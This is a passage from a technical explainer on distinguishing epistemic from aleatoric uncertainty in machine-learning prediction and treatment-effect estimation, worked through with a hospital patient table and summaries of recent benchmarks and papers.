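Suppose instead that the true mean equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on, as it might if raising a drug's dose past a certain point adds no benefit. A line still fits perfectly within [−1, 1]. At x = 3 it predicts about 3, with a standard error of 0.52, but the truth is 1, so the prediction is off by nearly four standard errors. With 10,000 points on the same interval, the plausible lines agree more closely and the standard error falls to 0.05, but they still predict about 3, which is now off by about 38 standard errors.

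If the model allows parabolas as well as lines, the variance of the fitted value with the same 100 points rises only from 0.01 to 0.02 at x = 0, but from 0.27 to 8.4 at x = 3. Since the data are the same, this thirtyfold increase comes entirely from letting the function bend. The standard error at x = 3 is now 2.9, so an error of 2 is no longer surprising.

How well a function fits the observed data may not show whether it extrapolates well. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) fits straight lines to a linear and a nonlinear data set. The typical errors are similar, at 0.31 and 0.30, but the line is misleading outside the data only in the nonlinear case. According to *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018), if the true relationship isn't linear, the fitted value estimates the best linear approximation instead of the true mean. Its standard error then describes uncertainty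 about that approximation. Bayesian linear regression is also often too certain when the model is too simple, according to course notes from the University of Edinburgh.

Large neural networks can represent almost any function, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates quickly for inputs below 0.4 and is simple above that. Only about 18 percent of the inputs fall below 0.4, and the noise there is close to zero. The networks agreed on a curve that missed the oscillations, although one would expect them to disagree in that region. Regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated fits) had pushed them all towards a similar smooth function. Epistemic uncertainty stayed low and the predicted noise was too high.

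Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic uncertainty estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for bias, using held-out data or experts. Held-out data can reveal the missed oscillations, but not what happens at x = 3 if nobody has measured an outcome there.

### Uncertainty about a treatment effect

A treatment effect is a difference between two outcome functions, so a shortage of data on either one makes it uncertain. Write μ¹(x) for the predicted mean outcome with treatment and μ⁰(x) for the mean without it. Each draw from the posterior gives a pair of functions, and their difference is one plausible value of the CATE. Across draws, its variance is

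Var[μ¹ − μ⁰] = Var[μ¹] + Var[μ⁰] − 2 Cov[μ¹, μ⁰]

If two separate networks learn the functions, the covariance is zero and the variances simply add up.

In the patient table, each recovery rate has a variance of 0.16/500 = 0.00032, so the estimated effect of 0.6 has a variance of 0.00064 and a standard error of 0.025. If doctors had treated only 5 of the 1,000 patients and the same shares had recovered, the treated rate would have a variance of 0.032 and the untreated rate a variance of 0.00016. The standard error of the effect would then be 0.18, nearly all of it from the five treated patients. If doctors had treated nobody, the estimate of the treated recovery rate would come only from the prior. A uniform prior between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the standard error of the effect would be 0.29 even with 1,000 untreated patients.

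Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, use this to treat poor overlap as a special case of missing data. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | T = 1) = p(T = 1 | x) p(x) / p(T = 1)

If patients with covariates x almost never receive the treatment, the left-hand side is close to zero. The data used to learn μ¹ then contain almost no one like them, so plausible versions of μ¹ can give different predictions for these patients. If patients like x are absent altogether, the data for learning both functions contain no one like them. The variance of the estimated CATE rises in either case.

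That variance contains no outcome noise. Jesson and colleagues show this by applying the law of total variance to the effect itself:

Var[Y¹ − Y⁰ | x] = E[Var(Y¹ − Y⁰ | μ¹, μ⁰)] + Var[μ¹ − μ⁰]

The left-hand term of the sum is the average noise in an individual's effect, and the right-hand term is the epistemic uncertainty about the CATE. The CATE is an average over everyone with covariates x, so individual differences cancel out, and someone who knew both functions would know the CATE exactly. Noise affects this uncertainty only indirectly, by making the functions harder to learn. In the table, the 0.16 contributes only after it is divided by the number of patients.

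The noise in a single patient's effect remains, and the data can't identify its variance. Assume there is no hidden confounding, so that 80 percent of the patients would recover with treatment and 20 percent without. If everyone who would recover untreated would also recover treated, the effect is 1 for 60 percent of patients and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.24. If the treatment instead harms the 20 percent who would have recovered without it and cures everyone else, the effect is −1 for 20 percent and 1 for 80 percent, with a variance of 0.64. Both cases have a CATE of 0.6 and produce the same table, because we never observe both outcomes for the same patient.

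### Withholding a recommendation

Jesson and colleagues tested whether this variance identifies the patients for whom a program should make no recommendation. Their program recommends treatment if the estimated CATE is positive and no treatment if it is negative. It makes no recommendation when the epistemic variance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that a chosen share of patients receive none. They note that in practice the threshold should depend on the consequences of wrongly recommending a treatment and of wrongly withholding one.

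The usual alternative is to discard patients whose estimated propensity score is close to 0 or 1. This accounts for overlap but not for the amount of data. Among 100,000 similar patients with a propensity score of 0.01, about 1,000 are treated, while among four patients with a score of 0.5, only about two are.

The CEMNIST data set was designed to show this weakness. It uses images of handwritten digits in place of patients, and the treatment changes the outcome from 0 to 1 for even digits and from 1 to 0 for odd ones.

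- Nines make up half the data. There are 6,000 of them, about 666 of which received the treatment.
- There are about 666 twos, all treated, so the data give no information on untreated twos.
- Each other digit has about 666 images, half of them treated.

A good method should be least certain about twos and most certain about nines, which have the most data in total and twice as many treated images as most other digits. But the propensity score of a nine is only 1/9, so a rule that discards images with extreme scores removes nines soon after twos.

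The other data sets are closer to medicine. The Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP) was a randomised experiment on whether specialist home visits improved children's cognitive test scores. The benchmark based on it has 747 children and simulated outcomes, so the true effects are known. Its creator made the treated and untreated groups differ by removing the treated children of non-white mothers. Jesson and colleagues made a second version by also removing all children of unmarried mothers from the training data but not the test data. ACIC 2016, from a competition at a causal inference conference, has 4,802 records from a study of pregnant women and their children, with simulated treatments and outcomes.

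They compared six ways of estimating the CATE. Five were neural networks with dropout left on at prediction time, and one was BART, a Bayesian sum of many small decision trees. The table shows results for the simplest neural method, with a separate network for each treatment. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true CATE among the cases that still received a recommendation. Each row has its own outcome scale.

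| Data set | Share withheld | Error, withholding at random | Error, withholding by propensity score | Error, withholding by epistemic uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEMNIST | 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| IHDP | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| IHDP, unmarried mothers missing from training | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest error with all six methods on all four data sets, and it led to fewer wrong recommendations. For one of the networks on CEMNIST, after half the recommendations were withheld, 1.0 percent of the rest were wrong when that half was chosen at random, 0.5 percent when it was chosen by propensity score, and 0.0 percent when it was chosen by epistemic uncertainty. On the version of IHDP without unmarried mothers, epistemic uncertainty did better than the propensity score at every share withheld, from none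 to nearly all.

CEMNIST is the weakest evidence for the method's practical value, because its designers built it to make the propensity score fail. It also shows that withholding predictions can't make a bad model accurate. Jesson and colleagues report an error of 2.0 for BART on the digits, even with the best withholding rule. The true effects are all −1 or 1, so predicting zero for every image would have given an error of 1.

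The experiment that left unmarried mothers out of training is more informative. The networks were not given marital status, yet they disagreed more about the excluded mothers, because those mothers also differed in other recorded covariates. A simple model could predict marital status from these covariates with 75 percent accuracy. If marital status had been unrelated to every recorded covariate, the excluded mothers would have resembled those in the training data, and nothing in the inputs would have made the networks disagree more about them.

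All these experiments assume that there is no hidden confounding, which could make the functions agree on a biased answer. They also rank patients by variance alone, ignoring effect size. A common rule in the clinical framework of Gutman and colleagues is to defer when the uncertainty interval for the CATE includes zero. The two rules can lead to different decisions. With five treated patients, the effect of 0.6 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.25 to 0.95, so the interval rule would still recommend treatment. An effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.025 has a far smaller variance, but its interval includes zero, so the interval rule would defer. The interval rule makes sense if the aim is to avoid recommending the wrong treatment, but variance is the better guide to which patients lack data.

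### Later results with treatment-effect networks

Many treatment-effect networks have a shared encoder that turns the covariates into internal features, and two heads that predict the outcome with and without treatment. In *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025, first titled *Disentangling Doubt in Deep Causal AI*), Cooper Doyle measured how much of the disagreement comes from each part. The method runs the network with dropout only in the encoder, then only in the heads, and takes the variance of the predictions each time. On the data set where Doyle checked this, the two variances added up almost exactly to the variance with dropout in both parts.

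The encoder part and the head part both measure disagreement between functions. Dropout in the heads changes the function just as dropout in the encoder does, and the network has no output for the noise because it trains on squared error alone. The current version of the paper no longer calls the encoder part epistemic and the head part aleatoric.

Doyle tested how well each kind of variance ranked the errors in estimated effects, using three simulated data sets in which some regions had few training points. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the variance ranks the errors perfectly and 0 means it doesn't help rank them.

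| Shortage of data in some regions | Encoder dropout | Head dropout | Dropout everywhere | Ensemble of five networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

The ensemble did best by far where the data shortage was strong and was almost useless elsewhere. Doyle's explanation is that the five networks learned different functions where data were very scarce but converged to nearly the same function in the other data sets, so they made similar errors there. Dropout was less accurate than the ensemble in the strong case but more consistent across the three data sets, since it keeps perturbing the network even when separately trained networks would agree.

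On real records of same-sex twins, with some kinds of twins made artificially scarce, the correlation with error was 0.89 for encoder variance and 0.85 for head variance. Doyle cautions that correlations were high for every kind of variance in these data, probably because the outcomes contain little noise. None of the variances reliably identified unfamiliar cases. At separating the fifth of the twins in the sparsest regions from the rest, they scored between 0.54 and 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5.

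Ranking errors and detecting unfamiliar patients are therefore different abilities, and methods for estimating treatment effects now rely on both. *Uncertainty-Guided LLM Semantic Augmentation for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) lists the main uses of uncertainty in these methods as stating confidence, detecting failures and choosing which samples to acquire on a limited budget. Its own method uses uncertainty to decide which records a language model should add further description to.

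## How accurately do current methods separate the two?

Current methods rank cases fairly well by aleatoric uncertainty and less well by epistemic uncertainty, but the size of either estimate is hard to trust. One recurring fault is that a network's systematic errors end up in its noise estimate, so some of the variance attributed to the data may come from the network itself.

### Tests without a true value

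A hospital can check a predicted length of stay when the patient goes home, but one stay isn't enough to check a predicted variance, which describes the spread across many similar stays. Each row of the patient table has 500 patients, so counting recoveries gives the unexplained variance almost exactly. Detailed records don't allow this, because hardly any two patients in them are alike. Epistemic uncertainty is even harder to check, since its true value depends on every function that remains plausible given the data.

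Most researchers therefore use a substitute task, usually training a network on one kind of input and checking whether its epistemic uncertainty is higher for another kind. Jiménez and colleagues object that a method can succeed at such tasks for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because unfamiliar inputs are not always harder to predict. For example, if height has no effect on recovery and the model has learned this, an unusually tall patient's recovery is no harder to predict.

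### A benchmark with known answers

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, got round the problem by inventing the outcomes. They kept the covariates of 13 real data sets, on subjects such as concrete, diamonds and health insurance, and discarded the recorded outcomes. They then built each task in three steps:

1. Draw one function from a chosen prior to serve as the truth.
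2. Evaluate it at the training inputs and add noise of known variance.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to the resulting data, with the same prior, and keep 1,000 draws from the posterior.

This posterior is correct by construction because the true function came from the same prior. Wizgall and colleagues confirmed that the posterior's central 90 percent interval contained the true function 90 percent of the time.

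They used three kinds of prior: Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small Bayesian neural networks. The noise was constant, rose steadily in one direction, peaked in two separate regions or jumped at a boundary. The training data either covered the inputs evenly or left out the outermost fifth. That makes 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, and they repeated each with 10 random seeds.

The true aleatoric uncertainty is the noise variance they added. For the true epistemic uncertainty at an input x, they used

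Var[f(x)] + (prediction − E[f(x)])²

where the variance and the mean are over the correct posterior. The variance is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. The squared term is the extra error of a model whose prediction differs from the posterior mean. Suppose the correct posterior for a patient's expected stay has a mean of 6 days and a variance of 0.5, and a network predicts 5 days. The true value is then 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A network that estimated the posterior variance perfectly would still report only 0.5.

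Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods, including deep ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximations, Gaussian processes and tree ensembles. They tuned each one by how well its total variance fitted held-out outcomes, which does not measure whether the split is correct. Across methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty.

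Two methods did best on both. VLGP fits one Gaussian process to the mean and another to the noise. SNGP-Het puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network's internal features and constrains the weights so that different inputs keep different features. The constraint seems to matter, since a similar method without it scored 0.38 for epistemic uncertainty, against 0.65 for SNGP-Het. Without it, a network can map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a training point, and later layers then cannot distinguish them. Adding the constraint to four other methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features raised their scores by 0.10 to 0.11, but it did not help ensembles or dropout.

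The methods ranked in a fairly stable order across data sets, noise patterns and priors. Methods did better when the truth came from a prior like their own, and tree-based methods rose about four places in the ranking when it did. Still, the best three and the worst two methods for epistemic uncertainty were the same under every prior. The benchmark covers only numerical outcomes with Gaussian noise, and its neural-network prior is small and smooth, so the scores may not carry over to diagnoses or images.

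### Red and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also examined whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair substitute for measuring epistemic uncertainty directly. They trained the methods on eleven chemical measurements of white wines, then used epistemic uncertainty to separate red wines from white wines held back from training. The score is the probability that a random red wine gets a higher epistemic uncertainty than a random held-back white wine, so guessing gives 0.5.

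Red wines differ so much chemically from the training data that distance from that data alone scores 0.98. The methods ranked in much the same order on this easy version as on the main benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

The harder version kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, about 134 of each. These red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements, such as low sulfur dioxide with high volatile acidity. The ranking of the methods now had little or no correlation with their ranking in the benchmark (−0.02 to 0.28, depending on the definition of true epistemic uncertainty).

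| | Score, all wines | Score, equally distant wines | Uncertainty of equally distant reds relative to whites | Correlation with the true variance, holding distance fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.37 |
| VLGP | 0.98 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Correct posterior variance | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 1 |

The ensemble detected that the red wines were different, but VLGP and SNGP-Het were much better at ranking wines like those in the training data. A hospital that wants to detect a new kind of patient might therefore need a different method from one that wants to rank its usual patients.

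Even the correct posterior variance scores only 0.64 on the equally distant wines, whereas a classifier trained to tell red from white scores 0.95. A perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would therefore look mediocre on a detection test. This example covers only one shift between two small groups of wines, so it shows that judging uncertainty estimates by detection scores can mislead, but not how often it does.

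### Estimates that move together

Splitting total uncertainty adds little information if the epistemic and aleatoric estimates always rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues reported strong correlations between them in 2024, a result many critics have since cited. But the two should be somewhat correlated, because noisier outcomes in a region leave more functions plausible there. In the benchmark, the true rank correlation between noise variance and posterior variance is 0.42. The correlation is lower, and depends on the method, if true epistemic uncertainty is defined to include prediction error.

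| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Correlation between the true values, including prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Evidential neural network | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Most methods are close to the reference value of 0.42, and the deep ensemble is slightly below it. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the problem is less severe than earlier work suggested, at least if epistemic uncertainty means posterior variance. Under the stricter definition, the two estimates are too strongly linked for every method in the table.

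A low correlation doesn't show that a method is accurate, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with the noise. The two best methods in the benchmark both produce more strongly correlated estimates than the ensemble does. For VLGP, Wizgall and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this happens because the noise level is itself uncertain, and averaging over that uncertainty raises the aleatoric estimate. If the logarithm of the noise variance has a posterior variance of 1, the reported noise is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times what it would be without that uncertainty. Both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates would then rise where data are sparse.

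Some designs fit the two quantities separately, as *Deep Heteroscedastic Regression* does, so that the noise estimate can't distort the mean, but they still have to divide the remaining errors between the two. An older design, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, trains a second network to predict the squared errors of the first and then subtracts the noise variance. It was one of the two worst methods in the benchmark for epistemic uncertainty, and the subtraction is a likely reason. Without repeated measurements of the same input, the method had to use one noise level everywhere, so any variation in the noise stayed in the epistemic estimate.

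### Evidential methods

The other of the two worst methods was an evidential network. Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output a distribution over possible predictions, so it doesn't need an ensemble. For a yes-or-no outcome, the network outputs two numbers for each patient, α and β, which define a Beta distribution over the recovery probability and work roughly like counts of imagined recoveries and failures.

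Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, show why training can't find the right spread. For patients with a recovery rate of 0.8, Beta distributions with α = 8, β = 2 and with α = 800, β = 200 both predict 0.8 on average, but their standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.013. If the loss depends only on the average prediction, both fit the records equally well, so the data can't determine which level of epistemic uncertainty is right.

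Many evidential methods for classification instead average the loss over the distribution. This makes the answer unique, but the loss is lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point, however few patients there are, so the epistemic uncertainty disappears. For example, if the distribution is split evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, the expected loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.526 at 0.7 and 0.545 at 0.9, which averages 0.536. Predicting exactly 0.8 gives a lower loss of 0.500.

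Designers add a penalty for low uncertainty to prevent this. Jürgens and colleagues prove that the penalty's strength, which someone has to choose, fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training data. In simulations, they trained an ordinary network on 100 fresh data sets to measure how much its predictions varied. The evidential networks' distributions were far from this variation at every penalty strength they tried. Without a penalty, repeated runs on the same data could also give very different answers.

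Evidential regression has a similar fault. Its training data determine the total variance, but a free parameter, ν, sets the epistemic share at 1/(1 + ν). The same predicted distribution of outcomes can therefore have an epistemic share of a half (ν = 1) or a tenth (ν = 9). The usual penalty lowers ν where errors are large, including where outcomes are simply noisy. Noise then raises the epistemic estimate, which helps explain the correlation of 1.00 for the evidential trees.

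Many tasks need only a ranking, and Jürgens and colleagues think this explains why evidential methods have detected unfamiliar inputs well. This defence is weaker for regression, because the evidential network came near the bottom of the newer benchmark, which scored only rankings. On the easy wine test it scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

### Model error counted as noise

Ensembles avoid these faults, but they can report model error as noise when all their networks make the same error. Suppose patients of one age stay 3 days on average with one recorded diagnosis and 7 days with another, in equal numbers, and stays vary around each mean with a variance of 1. A network that smooths too heavily predicts 5 days for everyone. Every prediction is then 2 days from the correct mean, and the best-fitting noise variance is 1 + 2² = 5. Four fifths of that variance is model error, which the network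 could remove by using the recorded diagnosis. If every network in the ensemble smooths in the same way, they all predict 5 days, and the epistemic part is close to zero.

Jiménez and colleagues blame bias for the result on their oscillating curve, where the ensemble agreed on a wrong function and overestimated the noise. They distinguish two sources of such bias. Approximation error arises when the model class does not contain the true function, which is rarely the problem for large networks. Estimation bias arises because training on limited data needs regularisation, which pulls the fit away from the truth. They argue that no estimate of epistemic uncertainty based on disagreement can include this bias, because measuring it would require knowing the true function.

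The benchmark supports them on a much wider set of tasks. All 17 methods tracked the posterior variance more closely than the quantity that adds prediction error.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that ensembles miss part of the variance. They trained 200 networks on the same kind of curve, using 10 random starts on each of 20 fresh data sets. An ordinary ensemble of ten reproduced only the variation due to random starts, and bootstrap ensembles also underestimated the total variance. How much this matters depends on the task, since random starts accounted for most of the disagreement in the four tasks that Jain and Bates studied.

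### A calibration test for disagreement

Hoarau (2026) argues in *Can We Trust Our Models?* that although bias may make epistemic uncertainty impossible to estimate in general, recorded outcomes can still show whether the disagreement among a particular model's predictions matches its errors. Hoarau calls a set of functions epistemically calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same set of predictions, the outcome's frequency equals the average prediction. Equivalently, the variance of the predictions equals their average squared distance from the observed frequency.

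Suppose three networks give a group of patients recovery probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The variance of these predictions is 0.027. If 80 percent of the group recover, the predictions' average squared distance from the actual rate of 0.8 is also 0.027, and the group passes the test. If only 60 percent recover, the average squared distance from 0.6 is 0.067. The excess of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the error in the average prediction. The test therefore detects bias that affects a whole group.

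The calibration test doesn't detect bias that cancels out within a group. In the patient table, 500 of the 1,000 patients recovered. If the networks all ignored treatment and predicted 0.5 for every patient, they would not disagree and would match the observed frequency exactly, so they would pass. Yet each prediction would be 0.3 away from the recovery rate for that patient's treatment. Jiménez and colleagues define bias by the error for each input, so the test addresses only part of their objection.

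Within those limits, the test can distinguish between methods that are similarly accurate. Hoarau turned a set of small photographs into ten yes-or-no tasks. Dropout and a variant that switches off connections instead of units were well calibrated in this sense, while random forests did worst among the methods the test suits. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on simulated data that a straight boundary could separate, but poorly calibrated on the photographs. A method's calibration therefore depends on how well its assumptions suit the data. The test becomes harder to apply as networks are added, because the number of possible sets of predictions grows exponentially.

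### What the formulas estimate

The usual formulas can give a poor answer even when the model is unbiased and the posterior is exact, because people often read the aleatoric part as the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that it is only an estimate of that uncertainty, computed from the model's current posterior.

If nobody knows anything about a new drug, and every recovery probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the total uncertainty about whether one patient will recover is 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the entropy averaged over all these probabilities, which is 0.72 bits, and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.28 bits. The table compares this split with the actual effect of unlimited data.

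| True recovery probability | Uncertainty left by unlimited data | Uncertainty removed | Estimate of the amount removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |

The estimate is right on average over the prior, but it can be badly wrong for the drug in question. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind in simple models with exact inference, and the errors shrank as the data grew. They think this also helps explain why the two estimates correlate. With little data, the aleatoric estimate is itself uncertain.

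Despite their objection, the epistemic part works well for choosing which data to collect. In the experiments they reviewed, using it to select data gave better data than using total entropy, even though total entropy was the better estimate of the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove. Their explanation is that the epistemic part is a better guide to what the next observation will reveal about the parameters, which is what someone collecting data in small batches needs to know.

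The same distinction helps with a criticism from Wimmer and colleagues (2023), who, as Jürgens and colleagues report, questioned whether it makes sense to split total entropy into two additive parts. The new drug illustrates one difficulty. If someone learns that it cures either everyone or no one, with equal probability, this rules out every recovery probability except 0 and 1. Yet the epistemic part rises from 0.28 bits to 1 bit, which looks backwards for a measure of ignorance. Variance has the same problem, rising from 0.08 to 0.25.

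Kirsch defends mutual information as a measure of how much uncertainty more data could remove, which makes sense of the increase. If the drug cures either everyone or no one, a single patient's outcome shows which, but it reveals little if every recovery probability is possible. Mutual information is therefore a good measure of how informative an observation is, but not of how much somebody knows.

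### Disagreement that shrinks as models grow

Disagreement can also fall when the networks have learned nothing new, as it did between Kirsch's groups. If single networks' predictions have a variance of 0.04, the averages of groups of M networks have a variance of 0.04/M, which is 0.01 for groups of four and about 0.0006 for groups of 64.

In that case, comparing the individual networks recovers the disagreement, because total mutual information is the sum of the part between groups and the part within them. Wide networks are harder to handle because the averaging that Kirsch suspects happens inside them isn't visible in their final output.

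To test this idea, Kirsch took a single wide network trained on handwritten digits and searched for ten subsets of its weights that each still classified the digits well. The ten subnetworks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks did. Results for large image classifiers were mixed. For one family of networks, splitting a trained model into many parts improved the choice of which predictions to reject but made the predicted probabilities less well calibrated. Kirsch says the recovered disagreement is consistent with hidden averaging but doesn't prove it.

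The effect on how uncertainty estimates rank inputs is smaller than the effect on the size of the estimates. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into larger and larger groups, disagreement between the groups on unfamiliar photographs fell sharply, but the ability to detect those photographs declined only slowly.

### Uses that survive

Epistemic estimates are most reliable when used to rank cases for human review. A rule that withholds a chosen share of recommendations, like the one Jesson and colleagues use, depends only on the order of the patients, so it still works if every epistemic estimate is too small by the same factor. A fixed cutoff, such as a variance of 0.05, could stop flagging anyone after a hospital switches to a wider neural network.

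The best uncertainty measure to rank by depends on the reason for the review. Jiménez and colleagues note that total uncertainty is more useful than the epistemic part alone for deciding which predictions to withhold, because very noisy outcomes are also likely to be mispredicted. When the goal is to find unfamiliar patients, adding the aleatoric part can make the ranking worse. On the easy wine test, it lowered one Laplace method's score from 0.95 to 0.62.

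Current methods can also help choose which data to collect, because that too needs only a ranking. Their estimates of amounts are much less reliable. An estimate that 80 percent of a patient's uncertainty is aleatoric may reflect heavy smoothing, a wide network or an evidential penalty. Bickford Smith and colleagues advise checking a model against outside evidence before trusting it, whatever its own uncertainty. One such check for the noise estimate is to fit a more flexible model and compare the two on held-out patients. If the more flexible model has smaller errors, part of the apparent noise was model error. In the example of the two diagnoses, the estimated variance would fall from 5 towards 1.

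## What is inside the unexplained variance?

The unexplained variance of 0.16 in each row of the patient table comes from both chance and unrecorded differences between patients. A new measurement can explain some of it.

Suppose half the patients carry a genetic marker that the hospital doesn't test for. The marker doesn't affect who gets the treatment, so half the patients in each row have it. Treated patients recover at a rate of 0.95 with the marker and 0.65 without it, which averages to the 0.8 in the table.

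### Splitting the noise

The law of total variance, which split a prediction's variance across networks, can also split the outcome's variance across patients. Let U be any variable missing from the records. With U in place of the network weights, the law becomes

Var(Y | X, T) = E[Var(Y | X, T, U) | X, T] + Var(E[Y | X, T, U] | X, T)

Both terms here belong to the aleatoric uncertainty of a model that lacks U, because U varies across patients, not across the plausible functions that different weights define.

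For the treated patients, the marker gives these numbers:

| | Recovery rate | Variance within the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the marker | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Without the marker | 0.65 | 0.2275 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.1375 |

Each group's rate is 0.15 away from 0.8, so the variance of the rates is 0.15² = 0.0225. Adding the average variance within the groups, 0.1375, gives the total variance of 0.16. The marker therefore accounts for 14 percent of what looked like noise.

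If the hospital starts testing for the marker, a well-fitted model will predict 0.95 for patients who have it and 0.65 for those who don't, instead of 0.8 for everyone. The 0.0225 becomes explained variation, and the average aleatoric uncertainty falls from 0.16 to 0.1375, but the uncertainty for patients without the marker rises to 0.2275. Another measurement can't raise the average, but it can show that a particular patient's outcome is harder to predict than it seemed.

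The table doesn't limit how much of the 0.16 a hidden variable could explain. The variable would explain none of it if it were unrelated to recovery, and all of it if it separated the 400 who recovered from the 100 who didn't.

### The moving border

Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, the 0.0225 is epistemic before the hospital introduces the test if the hospital plans to buy it, and aleatoric if the hospital has never heard of the marker. The hospital's records could be the same in either case.

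Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting of the learning problem, which includes the inputs, possible outcomes, class of functions and data distribution. The division is clear within a fixed setting, but adding an input changes the setting. They argue that this generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data. Adding the marker has both effects. Before the test, the treated recovery rate is an average over 500 patients, with a variance of 0.00032. After it, there are two rates to estimate from 250 patients each, and their average variance is 0.1375/250 = 0.00055.

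Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give a practical reason to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other, and an analyst who treats it as ordinary randomness may miss this dependence. Suppose a ward will treat 100 more patients. If the recovery rates of 0.95 and 0.65 belong to patients with and without the marker, the outcomes are independent, and the number of recoveries has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 4. Now suppose the rates belong to a good and a poor batch of the drug, each equally likely, and all 100 patients will get the same batch. Each patient's outcome still has a variance of 0.16, but the number of recoveries will be about 95 or about 65, with a standard deviation of about 15.

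*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists nine schools of thought and shows that some of their definitions contradict each other. One defines aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in a chosen class would still make with unlimited data. Another defines it as the variance of the outcome at each input, whatever the model. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the line's systematic error is aleatoric under the first definition but not under the second, because a more flexible model would remove it.

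Kirchhof and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions before answering a user. At any given moment its information is fixed, so its remaining uncertainty looks aleatoric, but it could reduce that uncertainty by asking another question. The chatbot's input is always a string of text, so one can't explain the change of label by saying that the problem has changed, as one could when a column is added to the hospital's table. They would keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for rough communication, but they want researchers to state which source of uncertainty they mean and what task the estimate is for.

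In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty more firmly. They describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure an engineer is studying, and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the engineer. The wind load on a building varies regardless of what anyone knows, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited records, so their model of the randomness is also uncertain. Li and colleagues warn that blending aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can seriously bias an analysis.

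The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is easiest to defend once everyone has agreed what to measure. The variance in outcomes among patients with the same X and T is then a fact about those patients, whoever the observer is.

### Does noise mean that people respond differently?

The unexplained variance of 0.16 describes how much outcomes differ between patients under one treatment. Even if the table came from a perfect randomised trial, a large unexplained variance would not show that the drug works for some patients and not for others. As the two cases worked out earlier show, the same recovery rates fit individual effects with a variance of 0.24 or 0.64, which are the smallest and largest possible values.

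Let d be the share of patients harmed, those who would recover only without treatment. In the trial, 20 percent recover untreated, so a share of 0.2 − d would recover either way. Since 80 percent recover with treatment, the share helped is 0.8 − (0.2 − d) = 0.6 + d. The remaining 0.2 − d would not recover in either case. No share can be negative, so d lies between 0 and 0.2.

The effect is 1 for patients helped, −1 for those harmed and 0 for everyone else. The average of its square is therefore 0.6 + 2d. Subtracting the squared average effect, 0.36, gives a variance of 0.24 + 2d. The table below shows both ends of the range and one case in between.

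| | Nobody harmed | Y¹ and Y⁰ independent | As many harmed as possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would recover either way | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Helped | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Would not recover either way | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance of individual effects | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

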